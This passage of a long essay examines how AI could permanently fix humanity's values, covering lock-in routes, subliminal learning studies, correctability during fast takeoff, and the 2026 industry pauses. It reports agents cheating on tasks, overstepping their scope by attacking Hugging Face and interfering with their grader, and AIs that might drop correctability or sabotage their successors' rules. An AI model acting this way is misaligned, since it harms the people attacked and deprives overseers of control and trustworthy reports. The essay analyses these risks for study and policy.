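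Dai's objection supports premise 2 less than it might seem to. It suggests that a ruler could fail to preserve the values he intended, but if a bad argument corrupts the AI enforcing those values, the AI still has its weapons and its copies, and nobody else regains the power to choose. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about the first step, giving an advanced AI a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They expect that enough time and effort would solve this problem, but if people build ever more capable AI without solving it, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

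### Whether one power could stay dominant

To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its yearly risk of collapse below about one in ten million. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant AI-run institution could plausibly last that long. The worst natural disasters mostly threaten civilisation by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years, which a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive by using other sources of energy. Loyal AI systems could far outnumber everybody else, and the institution would need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The main threats it might not survive are powerful aliens and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

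They assume, however, that the institution is already dominant, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They argue that such an institution is feasible but don't claim that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build something whose goals they couldn't change later.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power would manage to make its values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Immortals could go on competing forever. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change a great deal, and software "rots" although it doesn't age. Hanson thinks only one scenario in the book could produce lasting dominance, in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than the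 rest of humanity combined. He considers this "foom" scenario unlikely. He also thinks that even a power that took over the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

His examples of changing values seem weaker than his doubts that one group could dominate. Firms change partly because their founders leave and new people replace them, and an institution that could wake its founders to check on their successors wouldn't change for that reason. The billion-year limit also offers little reassurance about the next million years. But the design of an AI-enforced constitution doesn't explain how one group would get ahead of all the others.

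MacAskill replies to part of this in his later essay, arguing that a country could enforce its own constitution within its borders without ruling the world. Its choice of constitution would still matter in the long run if the country kept a stable share of global power. Two rivals could also bind each other with an AI-enforced treaty, if each could inspect the other's military AI closely enough to confirm that it would obey the treaty.

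Hanson also worries that MacAskill's proposals for preventing a permanent choice of values could instead bring one about. In the book, MacAskill recommends a long reflection, along with rules to stop any one country or culture from crowding out the rest. Somebody would need enough power to enforce those rules on everyone, and Hanson thinks values would probably converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition.

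### Designed successors, long-lived rulers and settled space

Rulers have always died, and their children have grown up with different ideas. MacAskill expects AI to weaken both of these limits on how long a ruler's values last. He asks what would have happened if Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained a close imitation of it, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. People might also learn to edit their own minds. A zealot could then make himself permanently certain of his religion, or make himself always want to obey a teacher.

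Most future minds may be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator whose citizens were all designed to support the regime would have little need for secret police. Values could become permanent even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as old scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents and companies could end it by designing each new generation to share the moral views of their own time.

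Whether rigid minds would lose out to adaptable ones depends on whether adaptable groups can take anything from rigid ones. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first settlers can stay exactly as they are and keep what they hold, however they came by it. Earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, all ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. MacAskill's answer is that eventually there may be nothing important left to invent.

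Distance is another good reason to doubt that one set of values would stay uniform across a galaxy. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no central government could supervise settlements on the far side, and they might come to disagree about everything unless every probe carried its own AI to enforce the original values. Distance matters less for ownership, because settlements' values could drift apart for a million years without changing who got stars at the start and who got none.

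### How ten years in power could become permanent

A government might secure permanent power before anyone has invented the technology needed to keep it, such as immortality or AIs that enforce its rule. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for only 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Their hold on power could become irreversible during the first decade.

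This works only if each term makes the next one safer. Seventeen terms, each twice as long as the one before, add up to more than a million years. A government with a 90% chance of staying in power through each term has only about a 17% chance of lasting all seventeen. If the risk of losing power instead starts at 10% and halves every term, the chance is about 81%, and further terms hardly reduce it. Past regimes resemble the first case, and most of them eventually lost power. To achieve the second, leaders would need something that keeps reducing the risk, such as better surveillance, better forecasts or more loyal soldiers.

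An intelligence explosion might give leaders new tools for staying in power and respectable reasons to use them. For example, new technology could put biological weapons within many people's reach, and a government that introduced mass surveillance to prevent an attack would also become much harder to remove.

Liberal values could become permanent, just as a tyrant's could. MacAskill thinks it possible that the American founders' values are already on course to last indefinitely. Their constitution has preserved recognisable liberal values for more than two centuries as the country grew more powerful. If the United States reached superintelligence first and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, the decisions of the 1780s would shape the far future.

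MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, then removing a third of the variance would mean shifting the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other, which would still leave a great deal open in 2100. He presents the figure as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model, so it is best read as a judgement that events that shift the odds this century are fairly likely and that their effects would be large but incomplete.

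### How rules for today's AI could outlast it

The routes so far mostly involve somebody who wants to keep power, but values could also persist because nobody gets round to changing them. Tillman (2026) argues in Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* that the rules companies write for today's models may end up governing far more powerful ones.

The companies describe these rules as temporary. OpenAI writes its model specification for roughly the next three months, and Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude to change in important ways. Frequent revision is evidence against lock-in, but a document can keep its main features through many editions. Tillman gives four reasons this might happen.

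"Direct inertia" works through training data. Companies train new models partly on text that older models produced, so the new models may pick up the older models' habits along with their skills. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks. They then removed that instruction from the data and trained a second model on the first model's written reasoning, using only attempts in which it hadn't cheated. The second model still picked up a tendency to cheat.

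In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They told a teacher model to love cats, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded anything else it wrote. When they trained a student model on the numbers, it sometimes started to favour cats too. If traits could pass this way in general, companies would find it very hard to keep old models' values out of new ones.

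*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect to be much more fragile than this suggests. LoRA is a training method that needs relatively little compute. It leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to add to them. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers before training and about 50% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Without the standard introductory instruction that the student had seen during training, the figure fell to about 13%. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adjustment, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

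*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes). In the sequences it examined, five tokens carried an average of about 70% of the measured difference between the teacher's preferences and neutral ones. Other researchers had found that ignoring such tokens during training weakens the transfer, so developers may be able to block it.

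Hidden signals in numbers therefore look like a weak way to pass values down through many generations of models. This is uncertain because Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works. The cheating experiment is more worrying because it didn't depend on a hidden channel. The reasoning included open discussion of cheating, and companies might keep this kind of text because it led to correct answers. Tillman expects that developers can train away specific, easily noticed habits but thinks broad attitudes could be much harder to change quickly.

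"Institutional inertia" comes from the company itself. Its lawyers, engineers and executives have all agreed to the current rules, and agreeing on changes takes time. The company has built its training process around those rules and has learned where they go wrong from billions of conversations, whereas a new set might fail in ways nobody has seen. The people who wrote the current rules are also likely to be attached to them. During an intelligence explosion, busy staff might carry the same rules over to each new model.

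Customers can also resist change, an effect Tillman calls "user-and-developer inertia". OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o because many users were attached to its manner. Other firms build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests, and they would have to add their own safeguards if the model stopped refusing them. Technical standards such as the web's error codes have lasted for decades for similar reasons. This pressure applies only to existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may not have begun.

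"Norm-setting inertia" comes from public expectations, and it might do some good. If everybody knows that AI models show no special loyalty to a president or a chief executive, people would recognize a demand for such loyalty as a power grab. But the same scrutiny could also discourage useful changes, because people would examine each one to see whom it favours.

None of this makes a rule permanent. A company that urgently wanted to change its model's behaviour could usually do so, though with some difficulty. But premise 2 could still fail if nobody feels that urgency until the models are running much more of the world.

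### Competition that wears values away

Hanson distinguishes lock-in by a dominant power from a process that nobody controls. In this process, groups with different values compete, the values that help groups grow become more common, and eventually most of the world shares the fittest values, whether or not anyone thinks they are good.

A small advantage in growth can give one group nearly all the wealth if it lasts. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One spends part of its income on art, leisure and care for the old and grows at 3% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows at 4%. After a century the second group has 72% of the wealth, and after five centuries it has 99%. If AI made both economies grow ten times as fast, at 30% and 40%, the second group would reach 99% in about 65 years.

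Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar worry to humanity as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe as people lose influence over the systems that run society. Ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. For example, a government today needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives it practical reasons to keep them reasonably content. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the fighting, those reasons would weaken, even if election laws stayed the same.

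Later generations could try to reverse this, but they would have less bargaining power than people have now. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity can still avoid the outcome through serious research, regulation and international coordination. Their argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. A long plateau in AI might leave people with enough economic importance to defend their interests.

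Competition could also stop before it has eliminated the less competitive values. Finnveden and colleagues note that if people can easily give AI any goal, and AI pursues money and security equally well whatever its final goal is, then no set of values has much competitive advantage. In the example above, the art-loving group could tell its AI to reinvest at 4% now and pay for the art later. But this would help preserve whatever mix of values existed at the time. Combined with very long lives and an end to new inventions, it might stabilise the world's values without anyone making much effort to lock them in.

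### Users and chatbots that teach each other

People's values might also become less diverse before anyone writes them into a constitution. AI models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from those people in turn. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this loop could make a whole population confident of something false.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making observations of their own, which are noisy but correct on average. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. The users treat the AI as an independent source and forget that its opinion came partly from them. The group ends up with a false belief if

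(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence is multiplied each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so a piece of evidence counts 4 times after one round trip and 16 times after two. New observations can't outweigh early ones that multiply this way, so the group becomes ever more certain of whatever its first observations happened to suggest. If both weights are 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the repeated evidence fades and the group finds the truth.

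In the basic model, a hundred users with weights only slightly above 0.1 would be enough to cross the threshold for lock-in. The model may overstate how easily this would happen, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, and because it leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns without human help. It also concerns a question with a right answer. A question of values may not have one, and the loss would then be that everyone came to hold a particular view because of an early accident.

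Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority summarised everyone's opinions and sent the summary back, and each simulated person then revised their view. The four topics came from an online debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group settled near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four. Since the same small model played everybody and nobody encountered new evidence, this mainly shows that the loop can also occur in a simulation that uses language instead of equations.

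The researchers' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. They expected variety to decline over time, and faster whenever OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer human data.

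Variety declined among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates with enough data to test. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't sure what caused the drops. Less varied messages also don't show that beliefs are locked in, since people may discuss fewer topics with a chatbot without changing their minds about any of them. The study gives a reason to watch for the loop but doesn't establish that it is already fixing anyone's values.

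### Which routes need a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff matters most for the route that begins with a dominant power, because acceleration turns a small lead into a large one. In the earlier example, software doubles ten times and each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last. When the leading developer finishes the tenth doubling, a rival six months behind has completed only about three, so the leader's software is more than a hundred times as good. If every doubling took six months, the leader's software would be only twice as good. Hanson's doubts about dominance are therefore strongest if takeoff is slow. Values could still become permanent after a slow takeoff, since countries could agree to create a single authority, or each lock in its own constitution.

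Designed successors, very long lives and space settlement all depend on technology, and the speed of AI takeoff affects how soon that technology arrives and how much time people have to agree on rules for it. Speed also affects how unequal the world is when the first probes leave to settle space. If territory there goes to whoever arrives first, that inequality could last.

The gradual routes don't require a fast takeoff, and a slow one could strengthen some of them. With more years of ordinary use, companies would have more time to build products around a model's habits, and users and models would have more chances to learn from each other. Competition between groups would also have more time to take effect. People would have more time to notice these changes and push back, but by then some of their own values might have shifted, and they might not want to.

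## Fast takeoff and the chance to correct values chosen in haste

People usually correct a bad decision by noticing the harm, arguing about its cause and trying something else. The argument for waiting assumes that the same process could work with AI, so that if developers hastily gave a system poor goals, somebody would notice and the developers would change them. This process takes time, and a fast takeoff may not leave enough.

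### Short leads and slow corrections

A six-month lead gives a larger advantage the faster capability grows, even if growth doesn't accelerate. If capability doubles every year, the leading project's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's (2^0.5). If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable (2^6).

The same arithmetic applies to a company correcting its own mistake. Suppose staff find a flaw in an AI's goals and need eight weeks to agree on a change, prepare the training data and test the result. If capability doubles every year, the system will be about 11% more capable by the time they correct it. If capability doubles every month, the system will be about 3.6 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 256 times as capable, so the staff would have designed their correction for a much weaker system.

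Nobody knows how much scientific, political or military power being "64 times as capable" would bring. The calculation also assumes that rivals can't copy the leader, but at present they can. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow so closely. It calls following in this way "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream.

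Leads stay short while companies sell their best models to the public, because rivals can learn from those models. During a software intelligence explosion, a company might keep its newest systems to itself, leaving its rivals little to learn from. Leads would then be most likely to grow when AI was improving fastest.

Even a large lead might be recoverable. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse looked at whether the first country or company to expand into space could shut everyone else out. In their abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, they estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it enables a decisive strategic advantage. These estimates are only about space, and a lead in superintelligence itself could be harder to recover from.

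### Decisions made under pressure

People who are short of time tend to keep whatever is already in place. In his Forethought essay on the rules companies write for their models, Tillman imagines an AI whose intelligence doubles every week for two or three months, as each generation of models develops training methods for the next. That is roughly 8 to 13 doublings, enough to multiply its intelligence by between 256 and about 8,000. The people supervising the process would face so many urgent decisions that rewriting the model specification would look optional. They might train each new model to follow the previous model's specification because that seemed cautious, or without noticing that they had made a choice. The last model could be far smarter than any human and still follow rules written for an office assistant.

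Tillman gives two reasons to doubt that the AI could help write better rules during a fast takeoff. First, AI may remain better at tasks with a clear measure of success, and success is much easier to measure in AI research than in improving an ethical document. Second, staff might fear that the AI was misaligned, and a misaligned AI asked to rewrite its successor's rules would have an ideal opportunity for sabotage.

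Weekly doubling is an extreme assumption, and Tillman acknowledges that people dispute how likely such a sharp increase is. But the mechanism requires only busy people and a document that seems to have worked so far, so it would also operate at much lower speeds, though staff would then have more chances to notice the problem.

Once the pressure eased, the people in charge might not want to reopen the question. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill explains how they could gain so much power. Whoever aligns a superintelligence has to decide whom it obeys or which constitution it follows. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to the constitution. If the AI's labour soon makes up more than 99% of the economy, that board becomes something like a world government. The board could give power back by publishing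 the model or handing it to elected leaders, but it would also decide whether to do so.

Some members of such a board would have selfish reasons to keep the values they had chosen, and others would sincerely believe in them, since people who thought a set of values good enough to build into a superintelligence will probably go on thinking so. Voters, courts, strikes and foreign rivals often force an ordinary government to reconsider, but this board might face none of them. But the argument only holds if one project is far ahead. If five projects were within a factor of two of each other, each would have to take the others' objections seriously.

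### Keeping the AI correctable

The usual answer is to keep the AI correctable and leave its final values unsettled, so that any values developers wrote in haste would be temporary. In a fast takeoff, this works only if the AI stays correctable through every round of improvement and the people who can correct it use that power well.

Suppose there are ten generations of AI and each has a 95% chance of passing its correctability on to the next. The chance that all ten do so is about 60%. If each has a 99% chance, the total is about 90%. A slow takeoff might involve just as many generations, but it would give people more time to test and repair each one before it helps build the next, which could raise the chance of success at each step.

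An AI might also stop being correctable because it had thought about its goals. Training can make a system behave well without giving it goals that would survive its own scrutiny. To complete long, difficult projects, an AI has to be able to step back from a failing approach and ask what the approach was for. An AI that learned this skill from mathematics and programming might apply it more widely and ask whether doing what people tell it is the best way to achieve its other aims. Those aims could be a mix of habits left over from training, such as helpfulness and honesty, which sometimes conflict, and nobody can predict how the AI would resolve the conflicts.

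Every step in this argument has to hold for the danger to be real, and humans are a partial counterexample. People abandon a bad line of algebra within seconds but stay for years in careers they would leave if they thought about it carefully. An AI could likewise be very useful and rarely question its highest goals. This is less reassuring for the hardest work, such as alignment research, because hard research fails often and repeated failure makes people question their larger plans. Developers could try to detect and interrupt such reflection, but they would need to be able to follow the AI's thinking.

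AI developers may be losing the ability to control their systems. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). There is also recent evidence that AI systems don't reliably keep to limited tasks. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to interfere with the system grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its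 authorised scope in internal tests.

These are failures of narrow alignment, the kind of alignment premise 1 depends on. They don't show a model resisting an attempt to change its goals. OpenAI was able to contain the agents and hold back the model, so people could still step in, at least at this level of capability. But according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. A week's delay may matter little today, but in Tillman's scenario the AI would have doubled in intelligence in that time. Amodei worries that a group of more capable agents with a similar degree of misalignment could cause catastrophic damage.

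Even if an AI were perfectly correctable, its values would depend on who corrected it, and it would accept new goals from a dictator as readily as from a parliament. In his Forethought essay, Tillman looks for behaviours that would be good at almost any level of intelligence and in almost any economy. He suggests deep honesty and an absence of loyalty to small groups, but leaves out absolute correctability because it could be harmful where extreme concentration of power is a risk. It could also be harmful if AI would govern better than people, and Tillman finds it plausible that the best future requires AI systems that pursue the good more independently.

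Developers could reduce the risk from a dictator by requiring several institutions to approve any change to the AI's goals. Requiring more approvals would make it harder for one group to seize control, but it would also make an honest mistake take longer to fix. A few extra weeks might be acceptable in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they could be the whole period in which a fix was possible.

### A limited task, followed by a stable period

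Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, developed a plan that separates surviving the arrival of AI from deciding what to do with it. A project would build an AI for one limited task that removed the immediate danger of somebody else building an uncontrollable superintelligence. Humanity would then enter a stable period and could take as long as it needed over the larger questions.

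MIRI's standard example of a limited task is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical to each other down to their cells, though not their molecules. This would require technology far beyond what exists, but the AI would need to understand very little about human values beyond how to avoid doing damage along the way. A task that ended the danger would have to be much more drastic. Yudkowsky illustrates how drastic with the example of destroying the world's advanced AI chips, which he says he doesn't actually intend. He has guessed that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI, so one of them would have to act in that time.

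The plan works only if limited alignment is much easier than ambitious alignment, which seems likely. It also requires a task powerful enough to stop every other project and simple enough to specify safely, and it is less clear that one exists. Finally, the people who carried out the task would have to restrain themselves afterwards, and critics doubt they would. People can build computers in more than one way, so a ban on one kind of chip would have to expand, and whoever enforced it would be tempted to use the AI for other purposes. They would become a sort of world government, whether or not they intended to.

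Defenders of the plan reply that a project that immediately gave its AI humanity's ideal values to carry out would be taking over the world just as completely, with less time to think about what direction to take. The limited task lets people wait, and they could stop waiting early if the philosophy turned out to be easy. This is a good reason to prefer the stable period to the rushed alternative, but it doesn't make the people in charge more trustworthy. Their restraint would be easier to believe in if it only had to last a short time. Some people say the long reflection needs thousands of years, but with fast-running simulations of human minds, it might take only a few calendar years.

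A fast takeoff makes it more likely that one project will be far enough ahead to attempt the plan. It also means the project would have to get a very powerful system right on its first attempt. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have since called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### Choosing a process instead of values

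In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that converged. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general approach "indirect normativity". Developers specify a method for finding the right values, and the AI applies it. Christiano's "process", in which a person deliberates at length with help, is the same kind of approach.

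If developers in a hurry told an AI that only pleasure matters, and they were wrong, it would keep pursuing pleasure. If they instead told it to do what people would want after much more thought, it could discover the mistake without anyone correcting it, so this approach might work even if nobody could change the AI's goals later. But the question of what people would want must have a reasonably definite answer, the developers must build the procedure correctly at the first attempt, and sensible versions of it must lead to similar results.

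There are several reasons to doubt that they would. Somebody has to decide whose wishes count, for instance whether to include animals, AI systems or people who don't exist yet. Somebody also has to choose how to combine wishes that still conflict. Suppose that after ideal reflection, humanity is divided like this over population ethics (the shares are invented):

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
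|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Totalism | Critical-level theory | Person-affecting view |
| 35% | Person-affecting view | Critical-level theory | Totalism |
| 25% | Critical-level theory | Person-affecting view | Totalism |

If the view with the most first choices wins, the AI adopts totalism. If the least popular view drops out and its supporters' second choices count, the AI adopts the person-affecting view, which beats totalism by 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each of the others in a two-way vote, the AI adopts the critical-level theory, which wins 60 to 40 against totalism and 65 to 35 against the person-affecting view. People's preferences are the same in all three cases, so a developer who chose the counting rule in a hurry would have decided what to do with the galaxies.

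The idealisation itself may be just as sensitive. If the order in which people hear arguments affects where they end up, there is no single thing that they would want on reflection. The procedure could consider many possible courses of reflection and judge each by the standards reached in the others, but somebody would still have to choose a rule for reconciling the judgements. A rule that people accepted before they knew whom it favoured would be easier to defend than one developer's preference, but getting that acceptance takes time.

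People who favour the approach disagree about when the theory could be ready. Some want researchers to finish and publish it before AGI arrives, so that whoever builds AGI first will know what to do. Others expect it to take decades of experience with working AGI and much progress in psychology and moral philosophy. On the second view, a fast takeoff would rule out using the theory as an AI's initial goal, and it would have to be developed later, during a stable period.

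### Proposals to slow the explosion

More time would make all of these plans safer, but MacAskill's Forethought essay gives two reasons to be pessimistic about slowing down. If the United States slowed down, China could speed up, and progress might be so fast by then that a brief period of cheating would let China overtake. Laws against improving software are also hard to enforce, because the work is less visible than a new factory.

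He is more hopeful about what leaders want. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten everyone in power, in both Beijing and Washington, so most of them would probably prefer slower growth. Intelligence services would also have a good chance of discovering a rival's sudden acceleration. The two countries would therefore face the same choice repeatedly and could respond to each other's last move, which makes cooperation much easier than if each chose once and in secret.

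One of MacAskill's proposals is for a country or coalition to get far enough ahead that it can safely slow down at the critical time. It could then choose not to pool different companies' chips, since pooling would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power, and it could keep AI research dependent on human decisions. It might persuade rivals to accept its lead by promising to share the gains, since a guaranteed 80% of very large gains is better than an 80% chance of all of them and a 20% chance of nothing. But a lead big enough to make slowing down safe could also be big enough to dominate everyone else. MacAskill recognises this and prefers plans in which several companies, several democracies or the whole world share control.

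MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped bring in countries other than the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and these took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks this model suits decisions that nobody is yet wise enough to make, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

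Expiry dates become less useful as change speeds up. If AI squeezed a century of technological progress into a decade, a law with a 20-year limit would come up for renewal after two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that expiry could instead depend on the amount of computation done. That would solve the timing problem, but an expiry date helps only if somebody who dislikes the arrangement still has enough power to refuse to renew it.

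### The pauses of 2026

AI companies began to slow parts of their work in 2026, mostly for weeks at a time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said this had a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reported. By early December it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*.

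In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories say these tools don't yet exist and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global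 agreement. He favours checkpoints over an open-ended pause, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Once a model reached a given capability level, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but he wants a law to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

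Such a rule would act directly on what Ord calls the generation time. If every doubling in the earlier example needed a new generation and no generation could take less than three months, the ten doublings would take about 34 months instead of 19. Growth would settle at four doublings a year. A project six months ahead would then be about four times as capable as a rival under the same rule, whereas without the rule its advantage could exceed a hundredfold.

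Anthropic has set itself a much shorter wait of 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. In the same example, a two-week minimum would add only about ten days to the total, because it wouldn't affect any doubling before the ninth.

The company also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research has continued and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. MacAskill wanted commitments to expire so that nobody would be stuck with them, but a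 slowdown is less helpful if it can expire just as competition intensifies.

OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The company argues that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Limits set relative to human ability suit the problem of correction well, because correction depends on the gap between the AI and the people checking it. But Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea, and neither he nor Amodei has given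 a number for any threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Anthropic's wider strategy of staying near the front and pulling other companies towards better safety practices. He points out that the strategy also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

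### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Avi Parrack reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answering the title's question with "probably". In the abstract published by Forethought, he says the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, rather than a lead of a few months. As AI takes over research, computing power turns into faster research and more AI workers, so the United States could slow down and still speed up again later. He thinks the main risk is two things going wrong together, such as American companies slowing down while controls on chip exports fail.

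ChinaTalk compares two ways of slowing down. The first, limiting how much computing power American companies use or how far they let AI automate research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. The second is to keep building at full speed but release models later, which would leave China less to copy. Suppose learning from American models gives Chinese companies six months of progress. If American companies delayed each release by another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

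The second option does little to address haste, though it seems to require almost no sacrifice. The systems inside the companies would keep improving at the same rate, and those are the systems whose goals somebody may need to correct. Slowing AI research itself would help more but require a greater sacrifice. The estimates also describe the present gap between the two countries. In a fast takeoff, a small difference in when each side began automating its research could matter more than anything measured today.

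A national lead doesn't settle the problem between American companies either. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A company in that position can pause for a few weeks, but would find it much harder to pause for the year or two that Amodei wants, which is a good argument for making the rules compulsory.

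### The first two premises in a fast takeoff

Premise 1 is that people can build and direct powerful AI without settling long-run values. Speed doesn't make this impossible, since an AI doesn't need a theory of population ethics to design a better chip, however quickly it learned to do so. But in a fast takeoff, developers would have to make AI reliably correctable before the rapid part begins, because they would have little time to fix problems with correctability afterwards. The incidents of 2026 suggest they can't yet reliably keep agents to an assigned task, so the premise is unproven for a fast takeoff. It would be considerably more credible if developers had to wait several months between generations.

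Premise 2, that nothing people do before or during takeoff will irreversibly fix humanity's values, is harder to defend. Correctable AI is supposed to make it true. Yet if one project has a large enough lead, the likely futures narrow to those its leaders will accept, even if they have never thought about population ethics and their AI would change its goals when asked. A fast takeoff is compatible with premise 2 only if several groups stay close enough in power to make one another reconsider. People who want to leave humanity's values open would therefore have to decide, before takeoff gets fast, who will be allowed to change them.

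## Slow takeoff and the time for AI-assisted deliberation

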